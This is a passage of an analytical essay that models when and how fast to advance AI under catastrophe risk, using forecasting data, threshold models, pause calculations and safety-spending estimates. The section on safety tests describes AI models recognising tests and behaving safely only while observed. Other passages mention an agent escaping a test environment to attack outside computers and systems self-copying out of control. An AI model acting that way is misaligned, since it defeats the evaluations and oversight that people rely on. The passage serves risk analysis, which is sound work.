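Much of the disagreement is also about timing. The concerned group sees a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI will have severe consequences, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics see a 30% chance. But the concerned group expects AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expect this by 2450. The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would therefore do little to show which group is right. The 22 participants are an unusual sample, because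 the researchers chose them for their opposing views.

So far, events have tested forecasters' views on AI progress more than their views on its dangers. In a larger tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Experts were closer on this question, but the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their records give little reason to trust one group more than the other about the next 75 years.

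In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups predicted that AI would have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had predicted nine months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean they expect more danger. In the 2023 study, both groups thought that AI solving new mathematical problems would hardly change the risk of catastrophe.

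### Safety tests and incidents

Safety tests give more direct evidence than general progress does, but AI models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour during a test is less reassuring. The test in the earlier example raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If half of all dangerous systems recognise the test and behave like safe ones, it catches only 50% of the dangerous systems.

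| | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No system recognises the test | 50% | 1.2% |
| Half of dangerous systems recognise it | 36% | 5.8% |

An alarm is still strong evidence of danger, but a pass is now much weaker evidence of safety. More tests don't help if the same systems recognise all of them. Even an endless series of passes would then leave the probability of danger at 5.3%, as in the example of a dangerous system that causes no early incidents.

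Incidents in ordinary use avoid this problem, but the planner has to compare them with the amount of use. If people use AI five times as much, safe systems that once caused 0.1 incidents a year will cause 0.5, which is the rate she expected from dangerous ones. She also needs to know how many incidents companies fail to notice or report.

Many incidents provide no evidence about extinction. Fraud and misinformation, for example, may be equally common whether or not a system could cause a catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks outside computers is more informative, because it shows an ability to do damage and a tendency to exceed its instructions. But if engineers quickly stop the attack, the incident also shows that people can still control systems of this strength.

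Suppose dangerous systems cause five times as many such attacks as safe ones. If engineers can contain half of the attacks by dangerous systems and nine-tenths of those by safe ones, seeing a contained attack multiplies the odds that the systems are dangerous by 2.8 instead of 5.

### From present systems to stronger ones

Even good evidence about one AI system may not apply to its successor. Suppose that each new generation initially has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the incident rates are again 0.5 and 0.1 a year. With some probability, a new generation is dangerous if and only if the previous one was. Otherwise, the planner starts again from 10%.

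The next table shows her estimate for each new generation at its launch, after a very long series of generations without any incidents.

| Chance that the evidence carries over | New generation every year | New generation every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

If evidence from one generation has a 50% chance of carrying over to the next, the estimated probability of danger can't fall below 5%, however long the planner observes each generation. If the chance is 90%, releasing a new generation every three years instead of every year almost halves the remaining probability of danger.

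Evidence from earlier AI systems is least likely to apply to a new one that has an ability they lacked. A model that can't copy itself to another computer will never do so in a test, even if it would given the ability. That result is therefore no evidence about whether a successor with the ability would use it.

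## Unknown catastrophe thresholds

An AI system with a new ability is most worrying if AI causes a catastrophe only above some level of capability, called a catastrophe threshold, that nobody knows in advance. Similarly, if excess weight is the only danger to a bridge, and leaving wear aside, a bridge that has carried a 20-tonne lorry will last for as long as nobody drives anything heavier across it. An earthquake, by contrast, could destroy the bridge on any day, whatever it had carried before.

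Jones's run-time model treats AI as a state hazard, like living in an earthquake zone, where each year is as dangerous as the last and the total risk builds up over time. A catastrophe threshold is a step hazard, where society can stay safely at any level it has already reached and only going further is dangerous.

### How far to advance

Suppose levels of AI run from 0 to 1, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The lasting benefit equals the level that society reaches, and crossing the threshold ends everything, which counts as zero. If the planner jumps straight to level x, society survives with probability 1 − x, so expected welfare is

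x × (1 − x).

This is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

Advancing in small steps doesn't improve her expected welfare. Suppose she has safely reached 0.3. The threshold must then lie between 0.3 and 1, so the chance of safely reaching x is (1 − x)/0.7, and expected welfare is x(1 − x)/0.7. Dividing by 0.7 doesn't change where the expression is largest, so she still wants to stop at 1/2. A single small step from x gives the same result. It adds its own length to the benefit, but the chance that it destroys x is its length divided by 1 − x. The gain and the expected loss are equal when x = 1 − x. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 50%, however many steps she takes.

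Reaching 0.3 safely raises her average estimate of the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. But she knew when she made her plan that she would take the later steps only if she survived the earlier ones, so the plan already accounted for what survival would teach her. She can't respond to a catastrophe because it kills her. When the catastrophe is the only signal, moving slowly therefore gains nothing and delays the benefits.

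Now suppose that crossing the threshold produces a survivable signal with probability q. The planner can then go back to the last level she knows to be safe and stay there. A small step from x destroys everything with only 1 − q times the earlier probability, so she continues until (1 − q)x = 1 − x, which gives

x = 1/(2 − q).

The next table shows where she should stop, depending on how many equal steps she takes.

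| Chance of a timely warning | One jump | Two steps | Ten steps | Very many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Expected welfare is half the stopping point in every cell. A warning is no use to a planner who jumps, because the only level she can safely go back to is zero. After many small steps, she can go back to a level just below the threshold and lose almost nothing. With very many steps, a 90% chance of a warning cuts the overall probability of catastrophe from 50% to 9%, even though she goes much further.

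The example is too generous to AI in one respect, because a society at level zero has nothing to lose. Using Jones's figures for γ = 2 corrects this. Welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 at the highest level. Suppose that the gain of 16.7 grows in proportion to the level, and that there is a probability m of a threshold somewhere in the range, with every position equally likely. The planner should then go all the way if m is below 4.7% and not start if it is above 5.1%. Jones's single-choice cutoff of 4.9% lies between these figures, so the freedom to stop partway hardly matters. Reliable warnings matter a great deal, because a planner who takes small steps and has a 90% chance of a timely warning should at least start if m is below 51%.

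### Why a single choice can be right

A single-choice model gives the right answer for a planner facing an unknown catastrophe threshold, even though she can reconsider after every step, her losses are irreversible and she keeps learning. Nothing she can learn while alive would change her decision, so critics of static models are wrong to argue in this case that a planner who can reconsider should accept less risk today. If she can receive warnings of the catastrophe, however, a single-choice model understates how far she should go.

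The objection holds if the planner can learn where the threshold lies without approaching it. Suppose research will reveal the threshold's exact position after some years, however far society has advanced by then. The benefits of each level arrive evenly over time, and the discount rate is 4% a year. If the planner survives until the research is complete, she advances right up to the threshold. Until then, she should go no further than the levels in this table.

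| Years until research locates the threshold | How far to advance now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.44 |
| Never | 0.50 |

If the answer will come in ten years, she should advance only half as far as a static model recommends. She doesn't stop completely, because the first steps carry little expected loss and stopping would mean forgoing ten years of benefits. This result assumes that research can make progress without the technology being used. If a programme could study dangerous capabilities only by building systems that had them, the first example would apply instead, unless the builders could contain those systems.

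### Aquifers, pollution and carbon taxes

Economists developed much of this theory for natural resources. In an early version, Kemp (1976) studied how to eat a cake of unknown size. In *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) study an underground reservoir that becomes useless if pumping lowers the water below an unknown level, perhaps because seawater then flows in. Rain slowly refills the reservoir, so the manager can let the water rise by pumping less.

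If the planner knew the critical water level, she would aim for the same long-run level wherever she started. Because she doesn't know it, there is a range of levels at which she should pump exactly as much as the rain replaces. Letting the water fall further would be too risky, and letting it rise would be pointless because the present level has proved safe. In the simplest AI example, this range runs from 1/2 to 1, so a planner who inherits a level of 0.7 should stay there, even if her predecessor was reckless to reach it.

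The manager should keep lowering the water only while the extra benefit exceeds the chance of ruining the reservoir multiplied by the value of all the water it would otherwise provide. In Tsur and Zemel's numerical example, she lowers it 59% as much as she would without this danger.

*Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel 2002), a later paper, contains the general version of the small-steps result. Unless the catastrophe happens, the manager never has a reason to revise her original plan. If the critical level lies beyond the point where she plans to stop, she never learns how close she came to it.

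Tsur and Zemel distinguish an irreversible event, which makes the reservoir useless, from a reversible one, after which the manager pays for a clean-up and can continue at the same water level but no lower. If she knows where the threshold is, she never crosses it, so the distinction doesn't affect her policy. If she doesn't know, her policy depends on the size of the loss.

If crossing the threshold in the AI example costs society a fixed amount c and leaves it at its present level, unable to advance further, the planner stops at 1 − c. She goes to 0.8 if the cost is 0.2, but never starts if it is 1 or more. In the extinction version she goes to 1/2, because extinction at a very low level destroys almost nothing in that version. Whether a loss is reversible is therefore a poor guide to its size. Tsur and Zemel find a similar oddity in a full reservoir, where a large enough clean-up bill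 can rule out any lowering of the water but an irreversible event cannot.

The same paper compares thresholds with random events that could strike at any time. With random events, a water level that caused no trouble last year may cause trouble this year, so the range of safe resting points disappears. If the hazard rate is constant and the event destroys the reservoir, the manager pumps more than she would without the danger, because water she saves may be lost before she can use it. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe had a constant hazard rate whatever society did would have the same reason to hurry. This reasoning doesn't apply if using AI creates the danger.

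*Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant that causes damage when it crosses a fixed but unknown threshold. A manager repeatedly chooses a pollution level and can reverse the damage at some cost. How much she should experiment depends on the cost of restoration, what she already knows about the threshold and the discount rate.

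The AI example shows why the discount rate matters. If each unit of level brings a benefit of 1 a year and restoration costs 15, a planner who discounts at 2% a year stops at 0.70, and one who discounts at 5% stops at 0.25. The more patient planner gives more weight to the lasting benefit, while the restoration cost is the same for both. In the extinction version, the discount rate made no difference because the gain and the loss were both permanent.

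Small steps are also useful when a bad outcome shows up as poor returns. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Laiho, Murto and Salmi in which capacity can grow but never shrink, and existing capacity determines how fast information about its profitability arrives. Excess capacity loses money, but its owner stays in business and can stop building.

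Climate economists have applied thresholds to carbon taxes. In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) find a range of greenhouse gas concentrations within which emissions should exactly match what nature removes. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) add an unknown tipping point, beyond which the climate changes abruptly and irreversibly, to a numerical model of the economy and the climate. The policymaker learns about the tipping point's position by seeing how the climate responds in each period.

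The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and eventually lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The AI example suggests one reason why. A tax equal to the expected loss from another unit would be 0.11 at level 0.1, 0.43 at level 0.3 and 1 at level 0.5, because each advance narrows the range where the threshold could still lie and puts more at stake.

In a later study, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) model several tipping points that can affect one another. They find that accounting for these tipping points nearly doubles today's optimal carbon tax, lowers peak warming under the optimal policy by about 1°C, and raises the cost of delaying that policy until mid-century by nearly 150%. These results support caution about crossing a threshold, but they don't show that being able to learn along the way adds to that caution.

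### Catastrophes that arrive late

In these threshold models, the catastrophe comes as soon as society crosses the line, so a year without catastrophe proves that the present level is safe. Liski and Salanié think this assumption fits most real cases badly. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which it will melt irreversibly, and nobody would know for a long time. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back after the ice cracks but before it breaks, except that in their model the planner can't see the crack.

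They use the phrase "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier advances have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose the AI planner jumps to 0.5, and that a catastrophe, once triggered, arrives with a hazard rate of 10% a year. After t quiet years, the legacy is

e^(−0.1t) / (1 + e^(−0.1t)).

The legacy is 50% just after the jump, 27% after ten years and still 5% after thirty. It also depends on how quickly she advanced. If she had risen steadily to 0.5 over 20 years without a catastrophe, the legacy would be 30% when she got there instead of 50%, because many of the catastrophes she could have triggered early would have happened by then.

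How the legacy should affect her next move depends on whether going back would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the level at which she would stop advancing if she knew she hadn't crossed the threshold with the level she would aim for if she knew she had crossed it and the catastrophe was on its way.

If retreat does little to reduce the damage, the planner would aim for a higher level if she knew she had crossed the threshold than if she knew she hadn't. A larger legacy then makes her advance further, because she may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. In one of their simulated epidemics, for example, the planner would let infections settle at 300 if the health system could never collapse, at 50 if she knew she hadn't triggered a collapse, and at 110 if she knew she had.

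If retreat greatly reduces the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner more cautious, but only temporarily. In another simulation, she starts with 230 infections and imposes a complete lockdown if there is any chance that a collapse is already coming. As time passes without a collapse, she becomes more confident that none is coming and relaxes the lockdown until infections return to 230. Retreating can therefore be right even though the planner later returns to the level where she started.

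Extinction is an example of the fatalistic case if retreat can't prevent it. Everyone will die whatever the level, so retreating only loses benefits in the meantime. With a 2% discount rate and the same 10% arrival rate, a planner who makes a single jump should go to 0.60. A planner who can advance only very slowly should stop at about 0.55, because by the time she gets there, any catastrophe she had triggered would almost certainly have happened. Both go beyond 0.50 because even a doomed society enjoys the benefits for ten years on average.

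Liski and Salanié's model of a carbon budget gives the most extreme result. When retreat does little to reduce the damage, a planner whose legacy is above a critical level should emit as much as possible forever, which makes the catastrophe certain. Applied to AI, this would mean that people who think it is probably too late should race ahead. But the result depends on the assumption that nothing can stop a catastrophe once society has triggered it. If shutting down AI systems could still prevent the catastrophe, the same belief could be a strong reason to do so.

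Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden responded more leniently to Covid-19 than Finland and Norway did. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially impossible to contain and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. The comparison illustrates the model but does not test it, since nobody measured the beliefs it relies on.

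### Whether AI danger has a threshold

Some AI dangers could have a threshold. A system that can't copy itself to other computers can't escape in that way, however many people use it. If a more capable successor could copy itself and would do so at the first opportunity, the danger would begin at some level of capability between the two. Society could keep using the older system indefinitely without facing this danger.

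Misuse differs from a threshold risk because each year of access to a system that could help someone make a pathogen gives new people the chance to try, so ten years without a catastrophe don't show that the eleventh will be safe. A danger can also combine both forms. In a model by Guillouët and Martimort that Liski and Salanié discuss, crossing an unknown threshold raises the rate at which a catastrophe arrives.

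In the AI example, suppose that staying at a level also carries an annual hazard rate of 5% times that level. With a 2% discount rate, the planner now stops at 0.35 instead of 0.50. Stopping no longer makes her safe, because she faces a hazard rate of 1.7% a year for as long as she stays there.

A threshold could also move. If hospitals, armies and power grids came to depend on AI, a weaker system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the planner has reached 0.5 safely, so the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If growing dependence lowers it by 0.1, she faces a 20% chance of catastrophe even if she advances no further. Better defences would raise the threshold and allow her to go further.

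Capability doesn't lie on a single scale. A model might be far better than its predecessor at biology and no better at deceiving its developers, so it could cross the threshold for one danger while staying well below the threshold for another. Developers also can't always choose the size of the next step. If a training run produces a larger jump than they expected, the planner benefits less from warnings, as she does when she takes two large steps instead of ten small ones.

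A threshold is therefore a useful model for dangers that depend on a new ability, if that ability would cause harm soon after it appeared. The model gives little reason to treat every existing AI system as safe.

### The thresholds that developers set

AI developers use the word "threshold" in another sense. In their safety frameworks, a capability threshold is a level at which the company has said it will add safeguards or restrict access. The company chooses this level in advance, by judgement, and may not know the level at which a catastrophe would occur.

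According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named GPT-6 Astra on 1 September as its first model to reach the Critical level of its framework in cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities. Reaching the threshold therefore led to restrictions on a product, but it didn't mean that a catastrophe had begun or become inevitable.

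A few weeks without incident after the release also don't show that the full capabilities are safe. Because OpenAI restricted them, society has mostly tested a lower level of capability than the one OpenAI reached in its laboratory. Even without the restrictions, a few weeks would be weak evidence if attackers needed months to find a use for the capabilities.

The planner in the threshold models also knows exactly what level she has reached, but AI developers don't know exactly what level their systems have reached. On 7 August, more than three weeks before the designation, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. A company that waits for certainty about an AI system's abilities may pass its own threshold without noticing.

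A trigger chosen by judgement can still be useful. In the AI example, a planner with a 50% chance of a timely warning should stop at 0.67, but if better monitoring raises that chance to 90%, she can go on to 0.91. A rule that stops development at 0.67 until the better monitoring is in place would suit her well. The rule would not help if society had already crossed the threshold. There is a two-in-three chance in this example that the threshold lies below 0.67, so the planner also needs good monitoring long before she reaches the trigger.

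## Delay that lowers the risk, and what delay costs

A developer that stops at level 0.67 until it has better monitoring is waiting for the next step to become safer, not to find out where the catastrophe threshold lies. In most of the earlier examples, delay brought only information. In the main AI example, waiting ten years to learn the truth raised the planner's expected welfare from 328 to 335.1.

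Suppose instead that she already knows the risk is 4%, and that safety research reduces it by 10% a year. She does best to wait about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 1.3%, which gives her an expected welfare of 332.3. She learns nothing in that time and gains only because AI becomes safer.

A planner will give up AI that proves dangerous if waiting only lets her learn about the risk, but she may keep waiting if research can also make AI safer.

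### Danger from time and danger from progress

Whether a delay makes AI safer depends partly on how much of the danger is state hazard, which builds up with time, and how much is step hazard, which comes from each advance. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post, Damon Binder traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Gan writes the total, without any safety research, as

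H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. A system at level F has a state hazard of h(F) per month and a step hazard of k(F) per unit of progress, and each unit of progress takes t′(F) months. The total hazard is H = ∫₀¹ [h(F)t′(F) + k(F)] dF, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower development raises t′(F), and so raises the first term, but leaves the second unchanged. Slowing down without any safety progress therefore makes a catastrophe more likely.

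Suppose the state hazard is 2% a year and the whole advance carries a step hazard of 0.10. The last column shows the case where faster progress is itself more dangerous, so that halving the speed halves the total step hazard.

| Years taken to advance | Probability of catastrophe if step hazard doesn't depend on speed | Probability if faster steps are more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 14% | 22% |
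| 5 | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 22% |

In the middle column, society should advance as fast as it can. In the last column, there is a best speed, because moving faster increases step hazard but reduces state hazard.

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use the same distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress. As Jones summarises their earlier work, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but too poor to spend enough on protection, so faster growth could improve its chances. Suppose society faces a hazard rate of 1% a year until it is twice as rich and can afford to protect itself. With 2% growth this takes 35 years, and the chance of catastrophe before then is 29%. With 4% growth it takes 17 years, and the chance is 16%. Faster growth doesn't help in this way if the danger comes from the advances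 that produce the growth.

### A year's pause

Gan calculates what a pause could achieve if safety research is productive. His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements of the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. The 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

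Suppose the leading developer pauses for 12 months at the start. Each month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so 35.6% of it is left after a year, and the cumulative hazard of the later advance falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The existing system remains in use during the pause. Its state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as the research makes that system safer too, adding 0.018 over the year. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

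Gan fitted the model to this 40%. The AI Futures Project had judged that a government cap on risk, with independent assessors, would reduce the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan represented that policy as a year's pause and chose the 8.3% so that the pause would give the same result. The calculation shows how productive safety research would have to be for this judgement to be right, but it isn't evidence that research is that productive.

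The next table keeps the rest of his calculation and varies the productivity of research.

| Later hazard removed per month of research | Probability of catastrophe after a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 76% |
| 2% | 67% | 59% |
| 4% | 58% | 43% |
| 8.3% | 40% | 18% |
| 16% | 17% | 3% |

A pause also reduces the risk by fewer percentage points if AI is less dangerous to begin with. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same one-year pause would reduce it to about 4%.

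Gan also examines the effects of several proposed rules if safety research achieves nothing. One rule limits research on new capabilities to 7.7% of a developer's computing power, gives safety research 25% and leaves the rest for customers. It lengthens the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes developers use older models for their AI research. This slows progress most near the end, when the state hazard is highest, and raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 points.

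A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels in less time. This result depends on the assumption that fast progress carries no extra step hazard. If it does, the burst of progress after a pause could make a catastrophe more likely.

### The people who die in the meantime

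Gan's hazard doesn't include the people who die of other causes while a developer waits. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats these deaths as the main harm from delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

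Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would lower their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen their expected lives if the risk of extinction were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

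His main model lets society choose the date. The risk of extinction falls as safety research progresses, and people die in the meantime at a constant rate m0, which is 1/40 or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch the death rate drops to m1, about 0.07%. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

The starting risk doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects how long society should wait but not the risk it should finally accept. The table shows this acceptable risk next to some of Bostrom's waiting times.

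| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

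Long waits are best when the risk is high and research is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow research lowers the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast research makes a short wait enough. Discounting future years of life at 3% makes Bostrom's planner more patient. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting leads her to wait 29 years instead of launching immediately.

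The constant death rate makes waiting look too costly, at least at first. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths lie decades ahead, so a short delay costs fewer lives than the model implies. With today's actual death rate of just under 0.8%, and risk falling by 10% a year, the formula gives a launch risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. (It would be somewhat shorter in practice, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.)

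How soon a planner adopts AI also depends heavily on the benefits she expects from it. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Jones's planner with γ = 2 adopts AI immediately only if the risk is below 1.6%, assuming AI raises incomes but saves no lives. If AI also halves mortality, this threshold rises to 5.2%.

Even so, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of more than three years when the starting risk is the AI Futures Project's 75% and the monthly rate is Gan's 8.3%.

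Deaths during a delay are irreversible too, and they end all later choices for the people who die, just as extinction would. One way to compare these losses is to count lives. Just under 0.8% of the population dies each year, so even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. At Gan's rate of safety progress, a one-year pause does this if the risk at full speed is above about 1.2%. If research removes only 2% of later hazard a month, the risk has to be above about 4%.

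This count leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. A planner who values future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent their lives and a year's delay mostly would not. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads it that way in *Full speed ahead*, and he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

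People alive today would also disagree about the best launch date. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and that many of them won't live long enough to see a safer one. If leaders are always young and healthy enough to want another few decades of safety research, each generation of them might postpone the launch again.

### Whether to pause early or late

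Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research will progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away. The risk falls by 5% a year until then, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, and at 25% a year for another year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If society could also speed up development, it would do best to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

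Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, because what researchers learn then protects people during every later advance. A one-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 of 18, a pause does more harm than good.

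He also proves that, in general, a later pause is better only if the extra protection it provides afterwards outweighs the protection lost before it begins plus any increase in danger during the pause itself. Starting later could help because stronger models may make safety research more productive and because early findings may not apply to later systems. In his examples, neither effect alone makes a later start noticeably better. But if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best 12-month pause starts in month 9.2. It leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

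The disagreement is partly about the danger of keeping a finished but undeployed system. At the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause would carry a 45% chance of people losing control. In Bostrom's basic scenarios the undeployed system adds no danger, and in his pessimistic variant the general death rate only doubles, to 5% a year. His advice therefore best suits a developer that can securely contain AGI while studying it.

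A late pause also allows developers to test the real system. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separate the effect of tests from the effect of making AI safer. In one scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The tests still raise expected welfare by about 3%, because the planner can launch systems early if they seem safe and keep working on the others.

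### Promising safety and speed together

A regulator may want to limit both danger and delay. In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises that three companies' combined hazard rate of catastrophe will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each. She also promises that no advance will come more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake the companies.

Without any safety research, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so they would need at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling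 and the 12-month limit on delay.

Gan then looks for a plan that does keep them. The developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original path of development with 12.5% of its capacity instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. Between 57% and 69%, he doesn't know whether any plan would work.

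Under this plan, customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years and 13% of the total value over five. At the minimum productivity of 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could start with 7.5 months of safety research instead of 12 and serve some customers during development. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. Learning how well safety research works can therefore greatly reduce what customers lose from a delay.

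The plan is less reliable if early findings don't carry over to stronger systems. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan works only if research is more productive than Gan assumes. The ceiling alone also gives weak protection, since a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

### Other dangers during a delay

A society that delays AI remains exposed to other disasters that AI might have helped prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001% a year, so they are no reason to hurry. War and engineered pandemics could matter more.

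McAleese concludes that society should delay superintelligence if the other risks add up to less than about 1% a year. With his figures, the limit should be nearly twice as high. A year's delay raises the chance of surviving the launch of superintelligence from 50% to 51%, a relative improvement of 2%, so it is worth accepting other risks of up to just under 2%. The limit is above 1% because a pandemic, for example, doesn't reduce the chance of survival in the half of cases where AI would have destroyed humanity anyway.

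Binder's model similarly implies that society should launch when another year of safety progress would no longer improve its chances by more than the background hazard. He adds that people who mainly value their own survival would accept a riskier launch. Sharing safety techniques with them could increase the total risk if it persuades them to launch much sooner.

A pause could also backfire, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. For example, development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes, or an early pause that seemed pointless might make people unwilling to accept a later one. He thinks a developer that slows down while it is ahead runs fewer of these risks than a government ban does, because its pause ends naturally when competitors catch up. This also means that a developer with a small lead can pause only briefly.

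### Paying for safety

Society can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety in the time it already has. In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend. He assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He again values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

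The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. If Jones values the lives of one future generation as large as the present population, the best share of GDP to spend rises to 29.5%.

| Years until the risk materialises | Best spending per year | Risk that remains |
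|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 0.62% |

More time allows society to spend less each year and still end up safer. But the gain from extra time is small in this model, because spending can never bring the risk below 0.5%. Going from five years to ten lowers the final risk by 0.11 percentage points. Over five years, almost 4% of the population dies from other causes, so the extra time would not be worth it if AI could prevent even a small part of those deaths. Jones doesn't include these preventable deaths, because in his model society can't choose when AI arrives.

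Jones's result also depends on how productive safety research is, as does the case for Gan's pause. In Jones's main case, the first dollars spent each bring about three dollars of benefit. If spending were only a fifth as effective, that benefit would fall to about 60 cents and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones runs ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but it is zero in a third of them.

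### The pauses of 2026

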